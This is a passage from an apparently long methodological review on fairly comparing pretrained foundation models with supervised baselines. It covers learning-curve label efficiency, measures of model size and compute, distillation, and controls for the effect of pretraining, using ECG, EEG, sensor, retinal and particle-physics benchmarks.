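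The two formulas are equal when 0.4·N^(−0.3) = 0.02, which gives N^(−0.3) = 0.05 and a crossover point of N ≈ 21,700. The table shows the same calculation at other sizes.

| Baseline's labels | Baseline's error | Labels the pretrained model needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.291 | 66 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.226 | 324 | 0.32 |
| 4,000 | 0.183 | 1,825 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.163 | 6,490 | 0.65 |
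| 21,700 | 0.150 | 21,700 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.132 | 512,000 | 5.1 |

A ratio means little without the baseline's number of labels. In this example, the pretrained model needs a quarter of the baseline's labels at one size and five times as many at another. Beyond about 460,000 labels, the baseline's error is below 0.12 and the pretrained model can't match it with any number of labels. The absolute saving rises from 184 labels in the first row to about 3,500 in the fourth, so someone paying for each label may gain most at a size where the ratio looks unimpressive.

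The crossover point depends heavily on the floors. If the pretrained model's floor were 0.11 instead of 0.12, all else equal, the crossover would move from 21,700 labels to about 219,000. With a floor of 0.13, it would be about 5,600. The ratio at 1,000 labels would change less, from 0.32 to 0.24 with the lower floor or 0.45 with the higher one.

### Label efficiency on heart recordings

Al-Masud and colleagues applied this method to predicting heart-ultrasound findings from ECGs. They repeatedly halved the training and validation sets, down to 1/128 of the full data, and kept the mix of diagnoses, ages and sexes similar. At each size they fine-tuned ECGFounder, ECG-JEPA and ECG-CPC and trained S4 from scratch. They fitted the power law with a floor to each model's results.

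The paper's plot shows 1 − AUROC, so lower is better. According to the paper, the foundation models stay below the supervised baseline at every training-set size, meaning they performed better. The table gives the label-efficiency ratios relative to S4.

| Labels for S4 | ECGFounder | ECG-JEPA | ECG-CPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
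| 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The paper's abstract reports that foundation models improved label efficiency "3.3-9×". Those figures are 1/0.30 and 1/0.11, both from the table's 250-label row, where pretraining looks best. With 2,000 labels, the improvement is 1.6 to 2.5 times. The main text gives the ranges for 250 to 1,000 labels as 0.30–0.62, 0.11–0.42 and 0.21–0.40, but the upper ends are the values for 2,000 labels. The published curve parameters agree with the table.

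The ninefold figure is also an extrapolation. It implies that ECG-JEPA needs about 27 recordings to match S4 trained on 250, but nobody trained ECG-JEPA on so few. The full dataset has tens of thousands of recordings, so even 1/128 of it is more than a hundred. The formula tends to fail at very small sizes, so the ratios at 1,000 and 2,000 labels are more trustworthy. The description of the experiment mentions no separate tuning for each subset, so S4 may have performed worse on the small ones than it could have.

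The ratio also depends on the baseline. Al-Masud and colleagues fitted another curve to ECGFounder's own architecture trained from scratch. Against that curve, ECGFounder's ratio is about 0.20 at 250 labels and 0.42 at 1,000, compared with 0.30 and 0.51 against S4. The clinic should use the S4 ratios because they come from a practical comparison, whereas the from-scratch ratios come from a matched one.

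ECG-JEPA was the best foundation model below about 1,000 labels, and ECG-CPC was the best above that. The fitted curves cross at roughly 840 labels. The differences are small, though. The fitted AUROCs are 0.746 for ECG-JEPA and 0.739 for ECG-CPC at 250 labels, and 0.813 and 0.822 at 10,000.

The paper describes ECG-JEPA as learning quickly from few samples and ECG-CPC as having a higher ceiling. The first description is loose, since ECG-JEPA starts out ahead but has the smallest α of the three pretrained models, so it improves more slowly as labels are added. The ceilings are even less certain. Both models' fitted error floors are practically zero, which would mean that they could rank every patient perfectly with enough labels, and an ECG almost certainly doesn't contain enough information about heart structure for that. The evidence for ECG-CPC's higher ceiling is therefore its performance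 at the largest training sizes tested.

### Summarising a curve in one number

Álvarez Casado and colleagues summarised each model with a single number, the area under its learning curve with the labels on a logarithmic axis. They rescaled the axis to run from 0 at the smallest label budget to 1 at the largest, so the area is an average score. The logarithm gives a step from 4 to 16 labels as much weight as one from 90 to 360.

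They compared a pretrained network with the same network trained from scratch on identical subsets, in two set-ups. In the second, they also shifted the signals slightly in time and hid some sensors at random while training on the labels. The scores are *macro-F1*, the average over classes of a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

| Labelled episodes | First set-up, from scratch | First set-up, pretrained | Second set-up, from scratch | Second set-up, pretrained |
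|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.7 | 36.3 | 27.4 | 39.9 |
| 16 | 39.4 | 45.4 | 41.9 | 45.9 |
| 36 | 54.1 | 55.9 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| 180 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 71.7 |
| 360 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 78.6 | 76.5 |

In the first set-up, the pretraining gain fell from 7.6 points with 4 episodes (about 1% of the labels) to 1.4 points with all 360. Guessing among four classes scores about 25, so the largest gain came at a training-set size where neither model was very useful.

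The gain in area under the learning curve was nearly the same in both set-ups, at 3.91 points in the first and 3.74 in the second. But in the second set-up, the network trained from scratch overtook the pretrained one somewhere between 36 and 180 episodes. Those gains were calculated with training-set size on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the same scores would give gains of about 2.4 and 0.5 points. The logarithmic axis suits someone who expects to have very few labels, and the linear axis suits someone who expects to have most of them.

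Viering and Loog object that comparing the areas under two learning curves doesn't show whether the curves cross. *When Does Small Data Work?* (2026) gives a clear example. It compares tabular foundation models with conventional methods at classifying the state of crowds on the Hajj and Umrah pilgrimages. A foundation model ranked first by area on all three tasks, though the lead was statistically significant on only one. But at the smallest and largest training-set sizes, a foundation model led in only one of six comparisons, and a linear model or a tree-based method led in the other five.

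Two numbers describe a learning curve more fully than one. Hoiem and colleagues report the error at a stated training-set size and the *data-reliance*, which is roughly how much the error would rise with a quarter of the data. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 400 images per class, the error was 18.9% with pretraining on ImageNet photographs and 27.9% without. The data-reliance was 7.3 points with pretraining and 18.2 without. Adding the data-reliance to the error gives an estimated gap of about 20 points with 100 images per class, up from 9 points with 400.

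### Percentages and single sizes

A learning curve is also hard to use when it gives percentages of the labels without counts. *SS-DPPN* (Muna, Shawon and colleagues, 2025) tested a foundation model for heart sounds and reported that it did as well with 25% of the labels as a supervised model did with about 75%. The paper calls this a threefold saving, but a clinic with 300 recordings can't tell whether it is near the range where the saving applies. The ratio also holds at only one point on the curve.

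Avoiding the problem takes very little space. *VoxForge* (2026), which presents a foundation model for three-dimensional medical scans, gives the number of training cases beside each percentage, such as 3, 29 and 293 scans for one CT dataset. Readers can then judge how much weight to give a result based on training scans from three patients.

A comparison at a single training-set size cannot show whether the learning curves cross. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression better at small sizes. Benchmarking only on the full datasets would lead people with little data to choose decision trees when logistic regression would work better for them. Single-size comparisons can also mislead about pretraining, in either direction, because some published gains from pretraining grow with the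 number of labels.

### Measured and extrapolated crossovers

The strongest evidence for a crossover comes from training both models at dataset sizes on each side of it. Marcato, Pachalieva and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *A Foundation Model for Material Fracture Prediction*, using a transformer that predicts how cracks spread through a material. They pretrained it on simple rule-based simulations that need little compute, then trained it on detailed physical ones. With 5,000 detailed simulations, pretraining cut the validation error by 72% compared with training the same transformer from scratch. With 50,000, the two were comparable, although the paper also reports that pretrained models kept reaching a somewhat lower final error as the data grew.

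That number applies to the transformer. Marcato and colleagues attribute its trouble with small datasets to its few built-in assumptions about space. A convolutional network has more such assumptions and might have caught up with less training data.

When the measured curves don't meet, extending the fitted ones can give a very unreliable estimate of where they cross. Hoiem and colleagues published curve parameters for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, both pretrained and trained from scratch. They fitted each curve twice, once to all the training-set sizes with α free, and once to only the three largest sizes with α fixed at 0.5. At 400 images per class, the two fits agree to within about 0.1 percentage points for both networks. But extending the first pair of curves puts the crossover at about 4,200 images per class, while extending the second puts it at about 1.3 million. These data aren't enough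 to tell which estimate is closer, so the only safe conclusion is that the crossover lies well above 400.

Hoiem and colleagues treat four times the largest measured training-set size as the limit for accurate extrapolation. Even that can be too generous for estimating label counts, because learning curves flatten, so a small mistake in the predicted error rate becomes a large mistake in the estimated number of labels. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, fitted four formulas to results from up to 600,000 ImageNet photographs and used them to estimate how many photographs a network needed to reach 67% accuracy (the true number was 900,000). The fitted accuracies were off by only 1 to 6 points, but the estimated numbers of photographs were off by 120,000 to 310,000. Estimates from fits to 125,000 photographs were much further off.

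Extrapolating a learning curve is even less reliable when it starts from a handful of labels. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained image networks on one to five examples per class and fitted a power law to predict how much data they would need. In one case, the prediction was 12 times too high. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the error curve bends at first and straightens only later, so a line fitted to the early points extrapolates badly. Allowing for the bend reduced the overestimate to a factor of 1.9. Predicting only a limited distance ahead, then measuring again and refitting, reduced it to 1.2.

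Mahmood and colleagues also recommend collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each. They found that each formula tends to err in a consistent direction, so several formulas together give a rough range for the true requirement. The clinic could do this on a small scale. If the foundation model is still ahead at 200 recordings, the clinic can report the crossover as "above 200", label another 100 or 200 recordings, and run both models again.

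## Counting and matching parameters

The learning curves for heart recordings compared ECG-JEPA, which has 87.2 million parameters, with S4, which has 2.2 million. Giving both models the same labels doesn't show whether the difference in size matters. A clinic with a cheap computer may not be able to run ECG-JEPA, and a researcher may want to know how well a pretrained model of S4's size would perform. Both need to compare models under a size limit, but size can be measured in several ways, and the ranking of models depends on which you choose.

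### What a parameter count measures

*Stored parameters* are all the numbers a model needs to make a prediction. At the usual 4 bytes per parameter, S4 takes up about 9 megabytes and ECG-JEPA about 350. *Trained parameters* are those that training on the target task can change. A linear probe trains only 769 parameters, but the clinic still has to store the 85 million in the frozen network. The number of trained parameters affects how easily a model overfits a few labels, and the number of stored parameters affects whether it fits on the device.

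Neither count measures how much arithmetic a prediction takes, because a network can use the same weight many times. A filter with 11 weights that slides along one channel of a ten-second ECG does 11 multiplications at each of 5,000 positions, or 55,000 in total. The linear probe has about 70 times as many weights but does only 768 multiplications. Researchers report this arithmetic in *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations. Some count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation and others as two, so papers' figures for the same model can differ by a factor of two.

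*Latency* is the time one prediction takes, and *throughput* is the number of predictions per second when the model processes many cases at once. Both depend on the hardware and on how many operations it can do in parallel. Peak memory includes the network's intermediate results as well as its weights.

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that reporting only one of these measures can mislead, and that the parameter count is the most misleading. One of their examples is ViT-Base, an image transformer that cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a token.

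| Patch width (pixels) | Tokens | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 785 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 | 197 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 | 50 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 17 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The network applies the same weights to every token, so smaller patches add computation without adding weights. The version with the most parameters is the fastest, by a factor of 65.

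If several layers share one set of weights, the number of stored parameters falls but the FLOPs stay the same. A *mixture of experts* stores many blocks of weights but sends each input through only a few of them, so it has many parameters relative to its FLOPs. A deep network can also run more slowly than a wide one with a similar parameter count and similar FLOPs, because layers have to run one after another.

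### Eight models for movement sensors

Bräuer, Cauchi and Strodthoff (2026), in *Foundation models for movement data*, measured these computing requirements for four foundation models and four supervised baselines that recognise activities from accelerometer recordings. They ran every model on the same graphics processor in batches of 64 recordings.

| Model | Pretrained | Parameters (millions) | Peak memory (MB) | Recordings per second |
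|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyHAR | no | 0.117 | 135 | 1,029 |
| Inception1D | no | 0.474 | 181 | 15,062 |
| XResNet1D | no | 0.890 | 99 | 11,694 |
| S4 | no | 2.245 | 944 | 1,912 |
| UniMTS | yes | 5.185 | 780 | 2,085 |
| Oxford SSL | yes | 10.986 | 92 | 17,697 |
| ElderNet | yes | 11.391 | 94 | 17,507 |
| NormWear | yes | 136.131 | 4,260 | 110 |

UniMTS has half as many parameters as Oxford SSL, but it is more than eight times slower and uses eight times the memory. TinyHAR, the smallest model, is 17 times slower than Oxford SSL, presumably because it includes a recurrent layer, which must process the recording in order. S4, the strong small baseline for ECGs, needs ten times the memory of Oxford SSL here. Its weights take up only about 9 of its 944 megabytes, and the rest is mostly intermediate results.

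The same benchmark gives operation counts, but some of them can't be right. It lists about 1.2 million operations for Oxford SSL, which has 11 million parameters, yet a convolutional network uses nearly every weight at least once. The software probably missed the convolutions. Nauen (2025), who compared transformers for images, had to extend a standard counting tool to include operations other than matrix multiplication. An operation count smaller than the parameter count is a warning sign.

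NormWear is by far the slowest model, at about 9 milliseconds per recording. A clinic that reads a few dozen recordings a day would never notice the delay, but it would matter to someone processing years of data from thousands of wristbands.

### Matching stored size

Comparing a small pretrained model with an equally small one trained from scratch shows what pretraining adds at a given size. The ECG benchmark by Al-Masud and colleagues comes close to this comparison. The pretrained ECG-CPC has 3.8 million parameters and S4, trained from scratch, has 2.2 million. Both are *state-space models*, a type of network designed for long signals. After fine-tuning, ECG-CPC often beat S4 at reading adult ECGs, and it beat S4 on three of six tasks involving patient characteristics such as age and sex. The two tied on cardiac discharge diagnoses, and ECG-CPC had no significant lead on acute-care predictions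 such as admission to intensive care. Pretraining therefore helped a small model on some tasks, even without a much larger network.

Comparing models with equal parameter counts can be unfair when their designs differ. Dehghani and colleagues describe a language model that reads text one byte at a time. It doesn't need the large table of word vectors that most language models store, so its developers added layers to bring the parameter count back up. This made it much slower than competing models, because the extra layers take a lot of computing, while looking up a vector takes almost none.

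Matching operations can also be unfair, because it can leave models with very different numbers of parameters and layers. In a comparison that Dehghani and colleagues criticise, researchers shrank BERT until it did as much arithmetic as a new model, Perceiver IO. BERT then had 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million and 40. Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting comparisons matched in several ways when no single match is fair.

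The foundation model's size should also be an upper limit for the supervised baseline. EEGNet did best on brain-wave recordings with a few thousand weights, and enlarging it to 5 million to match a foundation model would probably make it worse. A baseline can also be too small. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues in which self-supervised pretraining beat supervised training on new diagnoses. The supervised model had only 1.51 million parameters, far fewer than the pretrained model, so its size may explain part of the result.

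The main drawback of this design is that developers rarely release foundation models as small as the baselines, so someone has to pretrain one.

### Plotting score against cost

Researchers can compare models of different sizes by plotting each model's score against the amount of a resource it uses, such as parameters, and finding the best model at each level. A model is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other model scores higher with the same amount or less, or scores the same with less. Models off the frontier are poor choices for someone who cares only about score and that resource.

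Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) did this for retinal diseases in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* They fine-tuned RETFound, a model with 303 million parameters pretrained on retinal images, and compact models pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on two of their four tasks, one using cross-sectional scans and the other photographs of the back of the eye.

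| Pretrained model | Parameters (millions) | Eight classes, retinal scans | Swelling from diabetes, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DinoV2-small | 22.8 | 95.86% | 93.01% |
| SwinV2-tiny | 27.6 | 97.93% | 99.24% |
| ConvNeXtV2-tiny | 28.6 | 97.96% | 98.87% |
| RETFound (best version) | 303 | 97.29% | 99.06% |

Models a tenth of RETFound's size scored higher on these tasks. RETFound came first only at grading diabetic retinopathy, a five-grade task with very uneven class sizes, where it reached 71.15%.

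The small gaps in the table mean little. Each score is the best validation accuracy over 100 passes through the data, so all the scores are optimistic. The swelling dataset has 2,264 images in total, so the gap between SwinV2-tiny and RETFound is at most four images. The evidence supports calling the compact models about as good, but not better.

Parameter counts need checking too. Isztl and colleagues list DinoV2-small-reg, which reached 97.14% on the scans, at 86.6 million parameters, the same as the much larger ViT-base. If the name is right and the count is wrong, this model would replace DinoV2-small at the low-parameter end of the frontier.

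They also rank models by accuracy per 100 million parameters, and DinoV2-small ranks first with 4.2. Tiny models score high on this ratio almost regardless of how well they work. A network with 1,600 parameters that guessed at random among the eight classes would score about 7,800.

Which models are on the frontier depends on whether they are compared by size or speed. In the movement-sensor benchmark, Oxford SSL had the best median rank after fine-tuning. If models are compared by stored parameters, the frontier runs from TinyHAR through Inception1D to Oxford SSL, and someone with a tight limit would pick one of the small models that were not pretrained. If they are compared by time, Oxford SSL is the only model on the frontier because it is the fastest of the eight as well as the best. Because of such differences, Dehghani and colleagues advise plotting the score against every measure of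 efficiency that researchers can collect.

### Fixing a limit

Someone who has to deploy a model usually knows the limit in advance, such as the memory of a device or the longest acceptable delay. A fair comparison can fix that limit and let each side do its best within it. The limit should be in the units that matter. A limit of 100 megabytes on the movement models would admit Oxford SSL and ElderNet, with 11 million parameters each, and exclude S4 and TinyHAR. (With fewer than 64 recordings at a time, all of them would need less.)

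A foundation model that exceeds the limit can still compete through *distillation*, in which a small *student* model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large *teacher* model. The clinic could fine-tune ECG-JEPA on its 200 training recordings, use it to estimate the probability of atrial fibrillation for each of 20,000 unlabelled recordings from the hospital archive, and then train a small network to output the same probabilities. The student would train on 20,000 examples instead of 200, so its estimation error should fall a great deal, though it would also learn some of the teacher's mistakes.

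Chemists often train small models of the forces between atoms by distilling a foundation model. According to *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), a review, they fine-tune the foundation model on only 10 to 100 accurate but compute-intensive calculations, then use it to label a large set of artificial structures for the student. In one study it describes, students ran about 10 or 100 times faster than the teacher, depending on their design, with force errors within roughly 5–15% of the teacher's. Comparing the student with the teacher shows how much accuracy the chemists gave up for speed. To find out whether they needed the foundation model, they would have to compare the student with a small model trained directly on the same 10 to 100 calculations.

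*TESSERA v2* (Ball, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares distilled students with their teacher and with other groups' models. The teacher and students turn a year of satellite measurements of one spot on the ground into a short list of numbers, which other researchers use as features for tasks such as mapping crops. The score below is an average over 15 tasks, each adjusted for chance.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
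|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 billion | 0.608 |
| Distilled student | 44 million | 0.593 |
| Distilled student | 21 million | 0.586 |
| Distilled student | 7 million | 0.577 |
| Distilled student | 1 million | 0.560 |
| AlphaEarth, from another group | 480 million | 0.560 |
| OlmoEarth-L, from another group | 308 million | 0.512 |

The largest student scored 0.015 below the teacher and 0.052 above TESSERA v1, the team's previous model, which didn't use distillation. The student with 1 million parameters scored as high as AlphaEarth. Ball and colleagues used these 15 tasks to choose their models, which favours those models, but the largest student also came first on 14 further datasets, scoring 0.647 against 0.614 for the next-best models. Mapping the planet for one year would take the teacher about 100 years on a single H100 graphics processor, and the students between two weeks and two years.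 But none of these results compares a student with the same network trained without a teacher, so they don't show how much distillation added.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) makes that comparison in particle physics. It trained small networks with and without a fine-tuned foundation model as the teacher. The networks learned to recognise jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The table shows how many unwanted jets the network rejects for each one it lets through, when set to keep half of the wanted ones.

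| Transformer student | Without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 parameters | 115 | 112 |
| 16,000 parameters | 318 | 488 |
| 84,000 parameters | 373 | 557 |

The 16,000-parameter network trained with a teacher beat the 84,000-parameter network trained without one. Another design, L-GATr-slim, builds in more of the physics. A version distilled to 20,000 parameters outperformed every tagger trained from scratch, including some with 150 times as many parameters. Physicists usually train such networks on simulated collisions, where labels are plentiful, so these gains concern model size more than label scarcity.

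The smallest transformer gained nothing from its teacher. The likely reason, given in another review, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), is that a student that is too simple can't represent what the teacher has learned. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a study of language models for code, adds that students may need some pretrained weights of their own for complex tasks. Distillation also needs a good teacher, and with 200 labels the clinic may not have one.

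For a fair test, the clinic would train the same small network in three ways: on its 200 labels alone, with the teacher's help, and by *self-training*, in which the small network labels the unlabelled recordings itself, keeps its most confident answers and trains on them. If self-training worked as well as the teacher's help, the gain would have come from the extra recordings, and the foundation model would have been unnecessary. *Training a Student Expert via Semi-Supervised Foundation Model Distillation* (2026) combines self-training with help from a foundation model to outline objects in images, a task whose labels take a long time to make.

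### What a larger pretrained model buys

Larger released foundation models are not reliably better than smaller ones. The clearest case is ECG-CPC, which led or tied for the lead in five of the seven task categories in the ECG benchmark. Four of its rivals were transformers with 87 to 97 million parameters. Al-Masud and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than scale.

The benchmark's table of models allows other explanations. ECG-CPC learned from 10.7 million recordings, while ECG-JEPA and ST-MEM, two of the transformers, learned from 174,000. HuBERT-ECG learned from a similar number to ECG-CPC, 9.1 million, and did poorly, but its pretraining task was different. ECG-CPC was also the only foundation model that the benchmark's own team had trained, so they probably knew best how to get good results from it. Small size isn't enough either, since MERL, with 4.6 million parameters,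 mostly failed to beat S4 at reading adult ECGs.

Chen and colleagues similarly found no consistent link between size and performance in EEG-Arena, their benchmark of 30 brain-wave foundation models. REVE-base outperformed the larger REVE-large, and ST-EEGFormer-small outperformed its larger versions. But when the researchers gave REVE-base 50 times as much pretraining data without changing its size, its average score rose by 6.7 percentage points for people whose data it had seen in training and by 4.2 points for new people.

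The FOMO25 challenge tested models with about as few labels as the clinic has. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) reports on 19 pretrained models that teams adapted using 21 labelled cases to detect strokes, 23 to outline tumours and 200 to predict age. Larger models ranked slightly higher, but the correlation was weak, and longer pretraining made no meaningful difference. The challenge provides little evidence about small supervised networks, because the supervised baseline for strokes and age had 90 million parameters. A network that size is easy to beat when it is trained from scratch on 21 cases.

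### Why size is hard to isolate

In all of these comparisons, something else changed along with size. A team that builds a larger model usually also chooses another architecture, collects different data and trains for longer. Even within one model family, a training recipe that suits the small version may not suit the large one.

To separate some of these factors, Li and colleagues pretrained more than 120 ECG models with between 20,000 and 200 million parameters on up to 2.3 million recordings. Half of the design space was convolutional networks and half was transformers, and both were pretrained with supervised and self-supervised methods. They then froze each model and trained a linear classifier on other ECG datasets. The *excess loss*, the part of the error that more parameters could remove, follows the same power law as a learning curve, N^(−α), except that N is the number of parameters.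 A tenfold increase in size halves the excess loss if α is 0.3 but removes only about a fifth of it if α is 0.1.

On new datasets, convolutional networks had the larger α and generally the lower loss at any given size. With supervised pretraining, a transformer would need to grow 19-fold to improve as much as a convolutional network does by growing tenfold. With self-supervised pretraining, it would need to grow 288-fold. Self-supervised transformers overtook self-supervised convolutional networks only at very large sizes.

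The 19-fold figure is more trustworthy because the supervised models all had the same pretraining task. The 288-fold figure mixes the effect of architecture with that of the pretraining task, because the self-supervised convolutional networks learned to match two halves of the same recording, while the self-supervised transformers learned to fill in hidden heartbeats. The study also left out state-space models, which did best in the ECG benchmark.

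Li and colleagues model the loss as a sum of three parts: a floor, a part that shrinks as the model grows and a part that shrinks as the pretraining data grow. A larger model can therefore bring almost no gain. If the size part is 0.02 and the data part is 0.10, even an infinitely large model would remove only a sixth of the loss above the floor, and removing the rest would take more recordings. Li and colleagues' supervised models stopped improving on their pretraining task at about 1 million parameters for this reason.

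Ball and colleagues found that larger models did perform better when the data grew with them. They trained 395 satellite models with a fixed architecture and worked out how best to divide a given amount of computing between model size and data. By their rule, with ten times the computing, the main network should be 2.3 times larger and trained on 4.3 times as much data. To test this, they trained three much larger teachers, and the score rose from 0.572 with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.608 with 2 billion, as the rule predicted.

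These experiments show what size adds to pretraining, but the clinic would want to know whether a larger pretrained model needs fewer labels. Testing this would require models that differ only in size, each adapted and tuned at 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels. The ECG learning curves hint that it might, since ECG-JEPA outperformed the much smaller ECG-CPC only when labels were few. But the two models also differ in architecture, pretraining task and pretraining data.

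## Separating the effect of pretraining from architecture and data overlap

When a released model outperforms a small network, the cause may be pretraining, a better design, or test recordings in its pretraining data. Four controls help researchers tell these explanations apart.

### Four controls

The basic control is the same architecture trained from random weights. Both runs should use the same labels, preprocessing, output layer and test set. The learning rate should be tuned separately for each run, because random weights have to change much more than pretrained ones. Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science*. For their network of 7 million parameters, they settled on a learning rate of 0.0005 from scratch and 0.000005 after pretraining. At the lower rate, the from-scratch network would probably have learned far too slowly.

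Even a well-tuned control can't show whether a gain from pretraining comes from the outside data or from the extra stage of training. To separate the two, researchers can pretrain the same architecture on the target task's own training data and then fine-tune it as usual. The clinic would train a network to rebuild hidden parts of its 200 training recordings before using the labels. If the result matched the released model, the millions of outside recordings would have added nothing, whereas if it were no better than training from random weights, the outside data would account for the whole gain.

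Researchers can also pretrain the same architecture on different amounts of data, changing nothing else. A badly tuned from-scratch run can create a false gain from pretraining, but it can't cause the pretrained model's score to keep rising as the pretraining data grow.

Finally, researchers should leave out any task whose data were in the pretraining set. Overlap spoils the other controls too, because only the pretrained network was trained on the test recordings.

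### EEG-Arena: 57 brain-wave tasks

Chen and colleagues used all of these controls except pretraining on the target data alone. Their benchmark, EEG-Arena, covers 30 foundation models and 25 supervised baselines, more of each than any of the eleven earlier benchmarks they list. Its 57 tasks come from 23 datasets and include imagined movement, sleep stages, seizures and emotions. Where the datasets identify the people recorded, they tested each model both on new people and on people whose other recordings were in the training set. They ran more than 20,000 evaluations in total.

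They ranked the models on every task by three measures and averaged the ranks. Foundation models outperformed the supervised baselines on most tasks. REVE-base, ST-EEGFormer-small, LEAD and HEAR-large did especially well on ordinary recordings. On bipolar recordings, in which each channel is the voltage difference between two electrodes, versions of BIOT had the best average ranks.

Two models' average ranks may cover different tasks, because many models can't run on every task and the exclusions for data overlap differ from model to model. SleepEEGNet, a supervised network, reached the top five on more bipolar tasks than any other model, but Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to its having run on more of them. Some ranks also reflect mostly luck. When models had to detect whether a listener was attending to the left or the right, nearly every supervised baseline scored within two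 points of 50% on new listeners. HEAR is also the team's own model, which they presumably know how to run better than the others.

The tuning of the baselines is a bigger concern. Chen and colleagues describe a standard training procedure that keeps the version with the best validation score, but no search over learning rates, filter lengths or other settings. EEGNet, the compact network that went from chance level to first place once Wang and colleagues tuned it, may also have been held back by poor tuning here. On the left-or-right task it scored 50.2% even for listeners it had trained on, while another small network, ShallowConvNet, reached 67.7% on the same data.

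Each foundation model also kept its own preprocessing, while all the baselines shared one pipeline that filters out 50 Hz mains hum. Several of the datasets come from American hospitals, where mains hum is at 60 Hz, so the shared pipeline left the hum in those recordings. The effect may be small, and at least two foundation models had the same filter.

The finding that foundation models win most tasks comes from comparing them with 25 mostly untuned baselines, although trying that many designs at default settings is itself a rough search. The matched comparison doesn't depend on those baselines.

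### The pretraining gain in EEG-Arena

For the matched comparison, Chen and colleagues fully fine-tuned ten of the foundation models and trained the same architectures from scratch. They did both with 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training labels, keeping the validation and test sets the same. They measured balanced accuracy on two-class tasks and macro-F1 on the rest.

With all the labels, eight of the ten pretrained models were ahead of their from-scratch versions after one pass through the data, and all ten were ahead at the end of training. The average gain from pretraining was 8.2 percentage points with all the labels but only 0.4 with 2% of them. All ten models gained from pretraining when they had at least 25% of the labels, which implies that with smaller budgets at least one did as well or better from random weights.

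The paper's abstract describes the trend accurately, but its discussion also concludes that pretrained models can outperform supervised ones when labels are limited. The paper cites the pretrained models' early lead as evidence, but that lead reflects how quickly they train on the available labels. An average gain of 0.4 points is weak support for the claim.

REVE-base's gains from extra pretraining data come from a controlled test, because the researchers kept its architecture and training method the same. Going from 600 to 30,000 hours of data produced gains of 6.7 points for people in the training set and 4.2 for new people. That increase is between five and six doublings, so the gains average about 1.2 and 0.7 points per doubling.

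This is good evidence that REVE's success comes partly from its pretraining data and not just its design. But the fine-tuning followed the main benchmark's procedure and used the full training sets, so the result doesn't show whether pretraining on 30,000 hours would work better than 600 when only 200 labels are available.

### Taking pretraining away

In their study of tuned EEG models, Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of pretraining by retraining four foundation models, first with pretraining on only the target task's training data and then with no pretraining.

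On TUEV, a clinical dataset with six kinds of event, LaBraM's balanced accuracy was 0.152 higher with its original large-scale pretraining than with pretraining on TUEV alone. The difference was 0.102 for NeuroLM and −0.001 for EEGPT. However, EEGPT scored 0.148 higher with its original pretraining than with random weights. Together, these results suggest that EEGPT gained a great deal from the pretraining stage and almost nothing from the outside data. Comparing it only with random weights would have credited the whole 0.148 to the outside data.

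The researchers suggest that LaBraM and NeuroLM need varied data to learn a good codebook, whose entries they use to represent short stretches of signal. EEGPT and Neuro-GPT work with continuous values and generally did well enough with the target data when it was plentiful. This explanation fits the results, but it is only a guess because there are just two models of each kind.

On the two smaller datasets, all four models did worse when pretrained on the target data alone. Removing pretraining altogether also hurt. On the imagined-movement dataset, it lowered every model's score by at least 0.017 on each of three measures. Wang and colleagues therefore call pretraining "indispensable" for tasks with scarce data. That is fair for these four architectures, which are very large for the roughly 2,000 labelled trials from eight people available to each training run. But a tuned EEGNet beat all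 four on that dataset, so the result doesn't show that the user needs pretraining.

The test without pretraining is also an imperfect control. The researchers kept only each model's core transformer and attached an ordinary classifier to it. NeuroLM normally answers by generating text, such as "yes" or "no", so for that model they changed both the pretraining and how it answers. On TUEV, the simplified version even scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher on two of the three measures.

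Two of the models, NeuroLM and Neuro-GPT, contain a language model pretrained on text. Wang and colleagues tested its effect by replacing it with three untrained layers. NeuroLM then produced empty answers. Neuro-GPT's score fell by more than 0.025 on the imagined-movement data, barely changed on the emotion data and rose slightly on the two clinical datasets. Pretraining in such models draws on more than one source of outside data, and a single comparison with random weights measures only their combined effect.

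### More pretraining data for particle jets

In a particle physics study, Elsharkawy and colleagues varied both the amount of pretraining data and the number of labels. They pretrained networks on up to 100 million simulated jets, then fine-tuned them to identify jets from top quarks. They used three pretraining tasks, alone and in every combination: classifying jets by type, generating realistic jets, and filling in the 40% of a jet's particles that had been hidden. They ran each fine-tuning three times.

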